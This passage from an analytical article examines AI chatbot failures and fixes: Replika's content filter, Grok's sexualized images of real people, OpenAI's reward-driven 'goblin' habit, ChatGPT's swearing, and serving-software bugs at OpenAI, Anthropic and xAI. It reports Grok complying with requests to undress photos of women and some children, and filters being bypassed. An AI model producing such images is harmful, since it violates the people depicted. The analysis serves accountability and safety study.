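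De Freitas pointed out that words in a post are not a diagnosis, and that people who post on Reddit are probably heavier users than average. The posts also underrepresent people like Kent, who had left because of the advances and were less likely to be on a Replika forum in February to express relief. The figures are good evidence that the filter hurt attached users, but they can't show whether it did more harm than good.

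Other research suggests that the effect is common. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) describes an analysis of 30 disruptions to AI companions. Expressions of anxiety, grief and suicidal feelings on Reddit rose immediately after these disruptions, and several of these reactions were worse where users had little support through the transition. Yet Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) found in *“Death” of a Chatbot* that no platform had deliberately designed a way for such relationships to end.

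People also become attached to chatbots that aren't sold as companions. The Decoder reports on a study of posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o. About 27% of the posts showed signs of a relationship with the model, while about 13% described depending on it for work.

A developer can't always give notice. If Luka had given all users a month's notice, it would have kept sending sexual messages to minors during that month. But Luka could have switched off sexual content immediately for accounts without a verified age, and given verified adults an explanation and a date for the change.

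### Grok's images of real people

Starting in late December 2025, X users posted photographs of women and asked Grok to put them in bikinis or underwear. Grok produced the images, often in public replies. NYU Stern's *The Grok Nudify Controversy* (2026) names Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, among the targets. It also cites Reuters, which found several cases of Grok sexualizing images of children.

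Nolan (2026) reports that researchers found Grok was producing thousands of nonconsensual sexualized images an hour. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives a total in the tens of thousands. At 2,000 an hour, Grok would have made 48,000 in a day, so either the hourly rate was a brief peak or the total is too low.

xAI introduced three restrictions in six days:

| Date in 2026 | Restriction | Where it applied | Layer |
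|---|---|---|---|
| January 9 | Only paying subscribers can make or edit images | Grok's public replies on X | Usage limit |
| January 14 | Nobody can edit real people into revealing clothing | The Grok account on X | Probably a filter |
| January 14 | Nobody can generate real people in bikinis or underwear where this is illegal | The Grok account and Grok in X, by country | Location check, probably with a filter |

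The first restriction was announced in Grok's messages to users, which said that image generation and editing were "currently limited to paying subscribers". *X’s half-assed attempt to paywall Grok doesn’t block free image editing* (Belanger, 2026) criticized news outlets for treating a chatbot as a company spokesperson. The Verge, quoted in Mashable's *Grok says it has restricted image generation to subscribers after deepfake concerns*, found that Grok had stopped making free images in its replies, but that any X user could still edit pictures with other tools on the site. TechSpot reported that the Grok app also remained open to people who didn't pay.

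Requiring a subscription was apparently meant to discourage abuse, because X can identify subscribers from their payment details. Luka had similarly argued to the Italian regulator that asking for a payment card would help verify age. Requiring a card may deter some people, but it did not change how Grok responded to those who paid.

Five days later, X's safety team announced "technological measures" to stop the Grok account from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothing, and said the measures applied to subscribers too. They were probably a filter, though the phrase could also mean a change to the system prompt.

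xAI's rule is closer to the right fix because it addresses the request itself. But a woman who wants to see herself in a swimsuit before buying it sends almost the same request as someone harassing her, and neither the photograph nor the text proves who is asking. The rule refuses both, which is sensible because refusing the shopper does much less harm than helping the harasser.

According to the statement quoted by DW, X would prevent all users from generating images of real people in "bikinis, underwear, and similar attire" in places where such images are illegal. The statement covers the Grok account and Grok in X but doesn't mention the separate Grok app.

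### Whether the blocks held

On January 15, the day after the announcement, The Washington Times (2026) wrote that multiple reports suggested the block on edits was not yet working. TechSpot mentioned reports that it was easy to bypass. xAI may still have been rolling out the filter then, so failures on the first day are weak evidence of how well it worked later.

At Grok's scale, a filter can block most of these requests and still fail visibly. If users kept sending 2,000 an hour and the filter caught 95%, Grok would still produce 100 images an hour, or 2,400 a day, and a reporter looking for examples would soon find some. A useful test would report the filter's failure rate. Testers could send a fixed set of requests, using photographs of adult volunteers, before and after each change, both on X and in the separate app. Outsiders generally can't test requests for sexual images of children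 this way, because producing such images is a crime in many countries, even for research.

In June 2026, WIRED reported that Grok's platform was still hosting explicit images of famous women, made without their consent. xAI removed the links that WIRED had found, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). Hosting existing images is a different failure from generating new ones. A filter on new requests doesn't remove files already on the server, so some of these images could date from before January even if the filter had worked perfectly since. Removing them requires searching the stored images, for instance by running a classifier over all of them.

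### Whether xAI changed the model or explained the cause

xAI blocked these images by country, which is good evidence that it did not, at that stage, remove the model's ability to make them. If the same request succeeds in one country and fails in another, something outside the model's weights must be checking the user's location. xAI could have retrained the model later, but neither the January 9 nor the January 14 announcement mentioned retraining.

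Retraining would be harder here than it sounds, because the harm comes from showing a particular person in an ordinary garment, such as a bikini, without their consent. Removing nude pictures from the training data might keep an image model from drawing nudity, but any model that can draw a beach will have learned to draw bikinis. Training could teach Grok to refuse requests to undress people without their consent, but Grok still couldn't check whether they had consented, so a firm rule in a filter may be the better safeguard even in the long run.

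xAI's statements described what it was blocking and did not explain why Grok had produced the images. According to TechSpot, the company continued to blame users. Users did write the requests, but Grok could have refused them. The simplest explanation is that xAI released a tool that edits anyone's photograph as instructed, with too little to stop it from following abusive instructions. The risk was not new, since Google had ruled out such images when it restored pictures of people to Gemini in 2024.

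California's attorney general opened an investigation into xAI, and several countries blocked Grok or began their own inquiries, according to LexisNexis. Investigators can demand internal test results and messages that outsiders can't see, though opening an inquiry doesn't establish what went wrong.

A lawsuit may also bring out some of this evidence. Devin Kim, who worked on Grok's post-training and is now president of the Center for AI Safety, alleges that xAI fired him for repeatedly raising safety concerns. *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns* (Mullick, 2026) reports that Kim mainly accuses Jimmy Ba, a cofounder who has since left, of opposing safety measures and retaliating against employees who wanted them. Kim says xAI dismissed him shortly before he was due to present safety findings to its leaders in September 2025. Neither xAI nor its parent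 company, SpaceX, had publicly responded when the article appeared in June 2026.

These are allegations, and the warnings described in the article concerned discrimination and information about weapons of mass destruction. If a court accepts the allegations, they would make it more plausible that xAI neglected safeguards in general, but they would not show that anyone had warned the company about sexualized images.

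## OpenAI's goblin habit: a prompt patch followed by a traced cause

xAI never explained why Grok had produced sexualized images of real people. OpenAI did explain a much less serious fault. From November 2025 its models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often, mostly in metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), published on April 29, traces the habit to a reward signal meant for one of ChatGPT's optional personalities.

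The goblin habit is a good case for studying fixes, partly because a program can measure it by counting the word "goblin". Measuring flattery requires a person or another model to judge each answer. OpenAI also tried both a prompt patch and a training fix, and because the habit was harmless, it had little to lose by publishing what it found. It still left out many of the numbers an outsider would need to check its account.

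### The search for the cause

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. The company began checking it for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for both words to be included in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and of "gremlin" by 52%.

A rise of 175% means the word "goblin" appeared 2.75 times as often, but OpenAI did not say how common it had been before. If one answer in 100,000 had contained it, fewer than three in 100,000 would have afterwards. People may also have been asking about different things in the two periods being compared. OpenAI did not find the numbers especially alarming at the time.

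With GPT-5.4, a few months later, both staff and users noticed a bigger increase. OpenAI then looked at which users were getting the goblins. ChatGPT let people choose a personality, and the one called Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". That is about 27 times its share. Compared with all the other responses together, the number of mentions per response was higher by a factor of

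$$\frac{0.667/0.025}{0.333/0.975} \approx 78$$

OpenAI reasonably argued that a trend picked up from the internet would have spread more evenly, but the figure doesn't show whether training was responsible. The Nerdy system prompt told the model to be "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise" and to make "playful use of language", which might lead any model to mention goblins. Users who chose that personality may also talk more about fantasy games.

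OpenAI next examined the reward signals. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers the model had produced during reinforcement learning, setting those that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" against other answers to the same task. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

Comparing answers to the same task controls for subject matter but not for other differences, such as playfulness. Goblins tend to turn up in playful writing, so a reward for playfulness could give answers with goblins higher scores even if the word itself had no effect. OpenAI could have checked this easily by replacing "goblin" with "glitch" in a few thousand answers and scoring them again, but it reported no such test.

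If the reward favored playfulness in general, another playful tic could replace the goblins after a fix. The blogger Bogdanovici predicted that a model without its goblins would develop another stylistic marker. OpenAI did find that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

### How the habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality

OpenAI applied the reward only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, yet a third of the goblin mentions came from responses without it. To find out whether the style was spreading, the company tracked how often the model mentioned the creatures during training, with and without the prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion.

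This is the best evidence in OpenAI's account, because the prompts stayed the same while the weights changed, so the wording of the Nerdy prompt can't explain the rise. The equal growth also fits the formula from the first section, in which adding $\delta$ to a token's score multiplies the odds of that token by $e^{\delta}$. If training adds about the same $\delta$ whatever the system prompt is, a rare word's frequency grows by about the same factor under every prompt. With $\delta = 1.1$, a rate of 2% under the Nerdy prompt would become almost 6%, and a rate of 0.025% elsewhere would become 0.075%.

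This evidence still shows only a correlation with the Nerdy reward. Both rates rose while that reward was in use, but other rewards and data were also in use, and any of them could have made the model more likely to mention creatures under every prompt. OpenAI concluded that the evidence "taken together" pointed to the Nerdy training, which is a fair description.

The company also described a feedback loop that could spread the habit further. Developers often reuse a model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate them. If a reward has made goblins more common in those answers, the next model will start out mentioning them more often, including in conversations where the reward never applied.

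An invented example shows how fast this can happen. Suppose 1% of a model's answers mention a goblin. For each task, the developer samples two answers and keeps the one with the higher reward. If only one mentions a goblin, that one always gets the higher reward. Goblins then appear in 2.0% of the kept answers, since $1 - 0.99^2 = 0.0199$. A model that imitates those answers perfectly mentions goblins at the same rate, and after two more rounds the rate is 7.7%. If the developer now removes the preference and keeps answers at random, the rate stays at 7.7%. To lower it, the developer must also remove goblins from the examples.

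OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin". The loop could therefore have contributed to the habit, but the search can't show by how much. Bogdanovici pointed out that OpenAI gave no absolute rates or confidence intervals, and did not separate the effects of the Nerdy prompt, the reward and the reused data.

### What a retraining experiment adds

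OpenAI could settle most of this by training the same starting model twice on the same data, once with the original Nerdy reward and once with a version that ignores creature words. If mentions of goblins increased only in the first run, the reward would be the cause. Repeating both runs with creature words filtered out of the fine-tuning examples would show how much the loop contributed. This would be expensive for a full-size model, but a short run from a saved intermediate version might be enough.

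Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, ran a smaller experiment of this kind on two open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. They took user requests on many subjects and generated answers that each mentioned a goblin. They then fine-tuned a model on those answers under one system prompt and counted the goblin mentions in its answers under other prompts. One of the training prompts was the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt.

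The habit hardly spread from that line. After training, the model mentioned goblins 61.9 percentage points more often with the Nerdy line than with the other prompts on average. The result changed when the researchers first taught the model the same habit with no system prompt at all. These are averages over three special prompts:

| Training | Goblins with the special prompt | Goblins with other prompts |
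|---|---|---|
| With the special prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| With no system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| With no system prompt, then with the special prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

In the last row, training under the special prompt raised the rate everywhere, from 46.4% to 68.0% under prompts not used in this round of training. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a default persona, the helpful assistant that a model plays unless told otherwise, which also influences its behavior under other prompts. On their account, a habit spreads widely when training changes this default, but stays confined to the training prompt when that prompt puts the model in a very different role. Across four habits and 15 training prompts, they found that the further a prompt moved the model's internal activity from its default before training, the less the habit spread afterwards. The average correlation was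 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

The top row can be consistent with OpenAI's claim that the effect of the Nerdy reward spread by itself, because OpenAI measured relative growth, while Zhao and colleagues measured differences in percentage points. A habit can be almost entirely confined to one prompt when measured in percentage points and still have grown severalfold outside it. The gap between 63.8% and 0.4% is a factor of 160, and ChatGPT's goblins were already 78 times as frequent under Nerdy as elsewhere. Because ChatGPT is so widely used, goblins in 0.4% of its answers would still amount to a large number.

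The experiment suggests that the reused examples mattered more than OpenAI's short explanation implies. A reward tied to one unusual prompt may only slightly affect responses to other prompts, whereas fine-tuning on ordinary conversations that mention goblins changes the model's default behavior directly. This evidence is indirect because Zhao and colleagues trained small models to imitate answers that always included a goblin, while OpenAI used reinforcement learning with a reward that only tended to favor such answers.

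They also tried to confine a habit to the prompt it was trained under, by penalizing the model during training if its answers without a system prompt changed. In Qwen, training under "You are a helpful assistant" had produced goblins in 39.4% of answers under other prompts. With the penalty, this fell to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly, from 56.0% to 61.0%. If this works on large models, a developer could train a nerdy personality without making the model's other personalities nerdier.

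### The four fixes

OpenAI made four changes, which acted on different parts of the problem:

| Fix | Kind | Did it help GPT-5.5? |
|---|---|---|
| Retiring the Nerdy personality | Surface fix | Not enough, as goblins increased without it |
| Removing the reward that favored goblins | Training fix | Too late |
| Filtering creature words out of training data | Training fix | Too late |
| Telling the model in Codex not to mention creatures | Surface fix | Yes, if the model obeyed |

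OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions by the reasoning model GPT-5.4 Thinking then dropped. Based on the earlier figures, total mentions would fall by about 66% if Nerdy's users moved to other personalities and got goblins at the ordinary rate. The other third or so remained because the model's weights had not changed.

The two training fixes complement each other. Removing the reward stops the habit from growing, and filtering the data keeps the next model from inheriting it. A word filter also does less damage here than it did in Microsoft's Zo, where each mistake snubbed a user. If OpenAI throws out a good answer about trolls, it loses one training example among many. But like Zo's filter, OpenAI's misses any word that isn't on its list.

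GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Although it never launched with the Nerdy personality, it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had. By then the habit no longer depended on the Nerdy prompt. Employees noticed it immediately when they began testing the model in Codex, and OpenAI added a line to the developer prompt there to curb the habit.

Gizmodo printed that line on April 28, a day before OpenAI explained the cause. It tells the model not to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes Explicit Directive To 'Never Talk About Goblins'* (2026) quotes Ars Technica as reporting that the line appears twice in more than 3,500 words of instructions, and that the prompts for earlier models in the same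 file lack it.

The line was a sensible patch. Retraining GPT-5.5 over a figure of speech would have been excessive, and a goblin reference that gets past the prompt does no harm. A prompt line can have hidden side effects, as Anthropic's instruction to make Claude Code less wordy did, but this one was unlikely to, because few programmers need their coding agent to mention pigeons.

### Removing the patch

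OpenAI's post includes a command that starts Codex without the instruction. It copies GPT-5.5's instructions from a file on the user's computer, deletes every line containing the word "goblins" and launches Codex with the rest. OpenAI offered the command as a joke for people who wanted to "let the creatures run free", but it also lets users test the instruction's effect. The weights, the software and nearly all of the prompt stay the same, so any difference in how often the model mentions creatures comes from the deleted lines. When xAI blamed three lines for Grok's antisemitic posts, only xAI could run the equivalent test.

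Nobody seems to have published a careful comparison using the command. Some people inferred from the instruction what a comparison would show. Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, reasoned that companies usually keep system prompts short, so he assumed the model "would otherwise mention goblins a lot", according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026). Gizmodo found more direct evidence in chat logs posted by Barron Roth, a Google employee. Roth ran GPT-5.5 in OpenClaw, another agent program, and at least one of the agents had used the word "goblin" several times in one day. OpenAI's line was in the Codex prompt, so it presumably did not reach those agents, but one person's logs can't show how often the model generally used the word.

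One outsider tested GPT-5.5 through the API, both with the full Codex prompt and with no system prompt. Asked ten times what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, the model mentioned no goblins in either condition. Ten answers are weak evidence against the habit. The questions were also short and conversational, whereas the employees had noticed goblins during work in Codex.

The comparison also couldn't isolate the effect of the line, because the Codex prompt contains thousands of other words. When the same tester asked GPT-5.5 for a one-word verdict on goblins, it answered "Bad" all ten times without the prompt and "Good" all ten times with it. It is hard to see why an instruction to avoid the subject would change the verdict.

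A better test would give Codex the same few hundred programming tasks with and without the line and count the replies that mention creatures. If 1% of replies mention one when the line is missing, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one such reply. Measuring how much the line helps would take more replies, because it requires comparing two small rates.

### Whether the training fix worked

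The same procedure could test the training fixes on newer models. A low count with any instruction about goblins removed would be good evidence that those fixes had worked.

OpenAI has had at least two chances to show this. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) introduced the next family of models on July 9, and Wright (2026), in *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI 'Thinks.'*, reported that the company released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Abdullahi, in *OpenAI Tries to Exorcise Goblins, Gremlins, and Trolls From ChatGPT*, wrote that OpenAI was cleaning up the data for GPT-6. OpenAI's own post does not say which model would benefit first.

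No count of creature words in GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 output appears to be public, either with or without a prompt instruction. The training fixes are plausible because they act on the reward and the examples that OpenAI identified, but outsiders can't yet say whether they worked. People stopped talking about goblins, which might mean that the habit has gone, that a prompt still suppresses it, or that people tired of the joke. OpenAI could answer the question by repeating the count it ran on ChatGPT traffic for GPT-5.1.

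Goblins may also be unusually easy to suppress with an instruction, because the instruction can name them. In *GPT-5.6 dialogue behavior*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user describes trying to stop the model's less definite habit of building replies by reacting to the user's wording. The prompt described both the typical phrases and the pattern behind them. In each of three fresh chats at different reasoning settings, the model mostly replaced the phrases with synonyms and kept the pattern. Three chats judged by one person are weak evidence, but a stylistic habit is clearly harder to prohibit or count than a word.

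### Unprompted swearing in August 2026

ChatGPT's next noticeable verbal habit was swearing. In TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs*, published on August 20, a reporter describes ChatGPT using the word "fuck" in a chat about an anime series, though the reporter had written nothing stronger than "God damn". The reporter's colleagues and people on Reddit had noticed the same thing. Jordan News' *ChatGPT uses profanity more frequently as users notice sudden shift*, which relays a Business Insider report, mentions a recipe with an expletive in the line about sliced green onions.

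Nobody has established a cause. OpenAI declined to comment, and outsiders proposed three explanations.

Some users thought ChatGPT was copying them. Alexis Boger, who admitted to a "profanity-laced style", joked about having broken it. Copying probably explains part of the swearing, but not why the complaints came in August, since people had sworn at ChatGPT for years.

The TechRadar reporter suspected that OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company had updated that week, was behind the increase in swearing. The Spec tells models to avoid swearing by default but allows exceptions depending on context. However, publishing a document does not change a model, and a default against swearing would be an odd reason for a model to swear more. The reporter acknowledged not knowing whether OpenAI had intended the change.

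A change of model fits the timing better. According to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), on August 6 the company made GPT-5.6 Luna the default for free users and updated GPT-5.6 Sol for paying ones. Business Insider noted that the swearing began around the time of the switch to Luna. Because both groups' models changed on the same day, neither group can serve as a comparison for the other. Sending the same recipe requests to GPT-5.5 and Luna would be more informative, ideally in the app, where people saw the swearing.

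Even if Luna does swear more, that would only show which update was responsible, as the count after GPT-5.1 did for goblins. OpenAI needed several more months to connect the goblins with a reward. It says the investigation gave it new tools for auditing model behavior, and swearing is as easy to count as mentions of goblins. The company could check whether one personality accounts for most of the swearing and whether any reward favors answers that contain it.

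A wider rise in swearing among newer models does little to explain ChatGPT's. TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (2026) describes a November report by the AI testing firm Vals, which searched transcripts from 102 models for "fuck", its variants and a few milder outbursts. Vals found none in 88 models, but models trained after July 2026 swore more than older ones, almost entirely in their reasoning, the working-out that users rarely see. Runs with swearing succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 39% for all runs. Connor Frank, who wrote the report and does not claim to understand the cause fully, suspects that developers now train on harder tasks, where models get stuck more often and repeat the language of frustrated people in their training text. This theory fits ChatGPT's swearing poorly, because OpenAI had introduced Luna by July 9 and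 models don't get stuck on a recipe for green onions.

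## Failures caused by serving and product software, not by training

OpenAI's models learned during training to mention goblins, but a chatbot can also write badly when nothing is wrong with its weights. The serving software may make calculation errors or send a request to the wrong machine, and the product built on top of it may leave out text that the model needs.

### How sound weights can produce bad text

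Each time the model produces a token, the software has to calculate the scores of all the possible next tokens correctly and then pick one. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes how the software usually picks. It first discards unlikely candidates by keeping a fixed number of the highest-scoring tokens (top-k), by keeping the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen total (top-p), or both. It then draws at random from the tokens that remain.

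Suppose a model has to continue "The capital of France is" and there are only three candidates. The table gives the probabilities at a temperature of 1 when the software works, when a fault in the picking drops the likeliest token, and when a fault in the arithmetic gives "Paris" a score of 0 instead of 5:

| Next token | Correct score | Working software | Likeliest token dropped | "Paris" scored as 0 |
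|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 5 | 93.6% | 0% | 9.0% |
| a | 2 | 4.7% | 73.1% | 66.5% |
| Lyon | 1 | 1.7% | 26.9% | 24.5% |

The weights are the same in every column, but either fault makes "Lyon" more than 14 times as likely. A reader who sees "Lyon" can't tell which fault produced it, or whether the model was badly trained. At a temperature near zero, which should be the safest setting, software that drops the most likely token picks "a" every time.

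The mistake doesn't always make the answer wrong. After "a", the model can still continue with "city on the Seine called Paris", because it chooses each new token based on the text so far. In computer code, though, one wrong token can stop a program from running. If the fault occurs at one position in 1,000, an answer of 500 tokens has a 39% chance of containing at least one error.

### ChatGPT's gibberish in February 2024

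On February 20, 2024, ChatGPT began giving some users nonsense. VentureBeat's *ChatGPT goes off the rails with gibberish answers* (2024) describes answers that mixed Spanish with English, made up words or repeated phrases over and over. PopSci's *ChatGPT has been generating bizarre nonsense (more than usual)* (2024) quotes one that began "Would it glad your clickies to grasp-turn-tooth".

People guessed at the cause before OpenAI explained it. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT Has Been Losing Its Mind and No One Seems to Know Why* (2024) reports that most respondents to Gary Marcus's poll on X chose "corrupted weights". Others suspected hackers or faulty hardware. Corrupted weights were a reasonable guess, because a damaged copy of the weights could produce similar text.

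OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) attributes the chatbot's nonsensical output to a bug introduced by an optimization. Kernels, the small programs that do arithmetic on graphics chips, gave incorrect results on certain chip configurations. In simpler terms, OpenAI wrote, the model picked "slightly wrong numbers" when choosing tokens. Software refers to each token by a number, and neighboring numbers can stand for unrelated words, so a small numerical error can produce an entirely different word. Each wrong word then becomes part of the text the model is continuing, which makes further nonsense more likely.

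Seven minutes after announcing an investigation, OpenAI reported that it had identified the problem. It declared ChatGPT normal again about seven and a half hours later and published the explanation the next day. It did not say which chips were involved, how many people got gibberish, what the optimization was for or how to reproduce the error. But the gibberish ended with the repair, which is much better evidence for OpenAI's explanation than the company later offered for the cause of GPT-4o's flattery.

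### Three overlapping bugs in Claude

The ChatGPT fault was so obvious that nobody needed a test to notice it. Claude's faults in August and September 2025 were milder and took weeks to find. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three separate bugs:

| Bug | Began | Effect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | August 5 | Worse answers from Sonnet 4 | Corrected routing on September 4 |
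| Misconfigured servers corrupted the output | August 25 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, syntax errors in code | Rollback on September 2 |
| A compiler fault disrupted token selection | August 25–26 | Worse answers from Haiku 3.5 and probably other models | Rollbacks from September 4, then a new selection method |

In the first bug, Anthropic's software sent some requests for Sonnet 4 to servers set up for an upcoming version with a much longer context. At first this happened to about 0.8% of requests. The share rose after August 29, when Anthropic changed how it spread work across its servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, it reached 16%, according to InfoQ. The software also tended to send a user's next message to the same server as the last one, so some people got a series of bad answers while others got none. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message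 sent to the wrong type of server.

The compiler fault is a real case of the dropped token in the table. A compiler translates engineers' code into instructions for a particular chip, in this case Google's TPU. Claude's software calculated token probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler carried out some steps in 32 bits, which keep more digits. In the 16-bit format, for example, 10.01 and 10.02 both round to 10. Two steps at different precision can therefore rank different tokens first, and as a result the software sometimes dropped the most likely token.

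Anthropic had noticed a version of this problem in December 2024, when its software occasionally dropped the most likely token at a temperature of zero, and had added a workaround. In August 2025, its engineers removed the workaround while rewriting the selection code because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. Removing it exposed a deeper bug. The shortcut that the software used to find the top tokens quickly returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Anthropic replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation, which is slightly slower.

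### Why it took weeks to find the bugs

The routing bug ran for a month before Anthropic corrected it. Ordinary benchmarks were unlikely to catch it. Suppose a request sent to the wrong server was 10 percentage points less likely to get a correct answer. With 0.8% of requests affected, the average score would fall by only 0.08 points, and even with 16% affected it would fall by 1.6. On a test of 1,000 questions that the model normally gets 80% right, chance typically moves the score by about 1.3 points. A test run outside the public routing system would have missed the bug. Anthropic promised to run its quality tests continuously on the systems that serve the public, which addresses this weakness.

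Claude also often recovered from isolated mistakes, so a damaged answer could still pass a test. To reproduce the errors, engineers needed conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, but Anthropic's privacy rules limited access to them. The compiler bug was particularly hard to diagnose because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the behavior changed when engineers turned on debugging tools.

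The overlap between the bugs made them even harder to diagnose. Users of different models on different platforms reported different symptoms. Complaints rose sharply on August 29, but no one immediately connected them to that day's routine server change. Even experts can mix up the symptoms afterwards. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the Thai and Chinese characters to the dropped tokens, whereas Anthropic attributes them to the misconfigured servers.

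In a comment quoted by InfoQ, the engineer Mike Hearn criticized Anthropic for neglecting a simpler safeguard. He pointed to an apparent lack of unit tests, which check one piece of code against a known correct answer. A unit test for token selection could supply the scores 5, 2 and 1 and confirm that the token scoring 5 is kept. It needs no language model or private conversations. Hearn's criticism is fair, although such a test would have found this bug only if it had used one of the batch sizes that triggered it.

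Anthropic's early announcements were also incomplete. In its status log, *Model output quality* (2025), the company said on September 9 that it had resolved two bugs, which detailed user reports had helped isolate. Three days later it added that the second bug had also affected Opus 3, an older model, which it rolled back only that day. It could not reproduce the compiler fault in Sonnet 4, but rolled back that model's software as a precaution.

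### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

Complaints about Claude Code in March and April 2026 also had three causes, this time in the product and its settings. Anthropic introduced the first deliberately on March 4, when it lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before it acts, from high to medium. At the high setting, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. In internal tests, the medium setting had produced slightly worse results but much shorter waits.

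Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices explaining how to change the setting, but most users kept the lower default, and on April 7 the company restored the higher one. Anthropic had misjudged how much quality its users would give up for speed. The software had worked as intended, and the model was as capable as before.

The second cause was the bug that discarded Claude's earlier reasoning. Anthropic had meant to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a conversation after more than an hour, to make returning cheaper. Instead, the program cleared it at every turn from then on, keeping only the most recent block. Claude could still see what it had done to the user's code but increasingly lost the reasons for it, so it repeated itself and chose odd tools. Because text was missing, the servers also could no longer reuse their earlier work on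 the conversation. Anthropic believes this is why some people reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

This bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. It affected only conversations that had been idle, and an unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning suppressed it in most sessions, even when employees tried the public version. Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code, while the older Opus 4.6 did not.

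The third cause, the instruction limiting the length of Claude's answers, was itself a surface fix for a trained tendency. Opus 4.7 wrote more than its predecessor, and Anthropic says this made it better at hard problems but also used more tokens. The company tried to reduce the verbosity through training and changes to the display as well as through the prompt. The prompt capped the text between steps at 25 words. A model may need that text to work out what to do next, so the cap may have removed useful reasoning along with the padding.

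### Removing prompt lines one at a time

Anthropic connected the length limit to worse results through ablations, removing one line of the prompt at a time and running the same tests again. Write $A(s)$ for the model's score with the full system prompt and $A(s_{-i})$ for its score without line $i$. The estimated effect of removing the line is

$$\Delta_i = A(s_{-i}) - A(s)$$

A positive value means that the model did better without the line, though the difference may be due to chance.

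Testing more lines produces more false alarms. If a prompt has 50 lines that make no difference, a test with a 5% false alarm rate will still flag two or three of them. Anthropic also used several evaluations, which creates more opportunities for false alarms, and only one of them showed the 3% drop. It didn't publish the size of that evaluation. But the drop appeared in both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which makes a fluke less likely. Removing the line was sensible even on imperfect evidence, because Anthropic lost little by doing so.

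The procedure can also miss lines that act together. If two lines both tell the model to be brief, removing only one may change nothing because the other still applies. Testing every pair of lines in a 50-line prompt would take another 1,225 runs. Anthropic wrote that the length limit had hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes", so the same line might do more or less damage in a different prompt.

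Anthropic now plans to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on a broad set of evaluations for each model. It will also restrict instructions written for one model to that model. The length limit, which was meant to curb Opus 4.7's wordiness, had also applied to Opus 4.6.

### Grok Lite's word salad

On August 19, 2026, users of Grok Lite, a version of xAI's chatbot, began getting strings of unrelated words. One request for a PDF got a reply beginning "match it without and your they and two for planets", according to Gizmodo's *Grok Is Having a Hard Time* (2026). *Grok продовжує надсилати користувачам нісенітниці* (Сизов, 2026) relays, in Ukrainian, TechCrunch's reporting on the fault. It seemed to affect only direct requests on Grok's website, and Grok's account on X worked normally. Reloading the page often helped, but some users still got gibberish after several attempts. TechCrunch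 couldn't reproduce the problem, and xAI did not answer its request for comment.

OECD's *Grok Chatbot Malfunctions, Sends Gibberish Responses to Users*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database, states that xAI acknowledged a temporary bug and has resolved it. The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026) also attributes the replies to a technical glitch. The acknowledgment seems to have come from the Grok account on X, which called the gibberish a "rare temporary generation glitch". Gizmodo treated this reply as the chatbot's own answer, and Grok has been wrong about its own faults before. The same reply noted that xAI's status page showed no incident, although users were getting gibberish at the time.

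xAI does not appear to have published a technical cause. In July 2025 it had at least blamed an "upstream" code change for Grok's antisemitic posts. A serving fault is the likeliest explanation for the gibberish, because it appeared suddenly, came and went between attempts, and spared the account on X. The last clue is weaker than it looks, since Grok Lite may run on different weights from the account. One detail also fits poorly with a fault in token selection. A user found that Grok's source links led to websites about reinforcement learning research, whereas scrambled tokens would more often produce addresses that don't work. xAI could have settled the matter by naming the change that started the gibberish and the one that ended it.

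### How to tell a software fault from trained behavior

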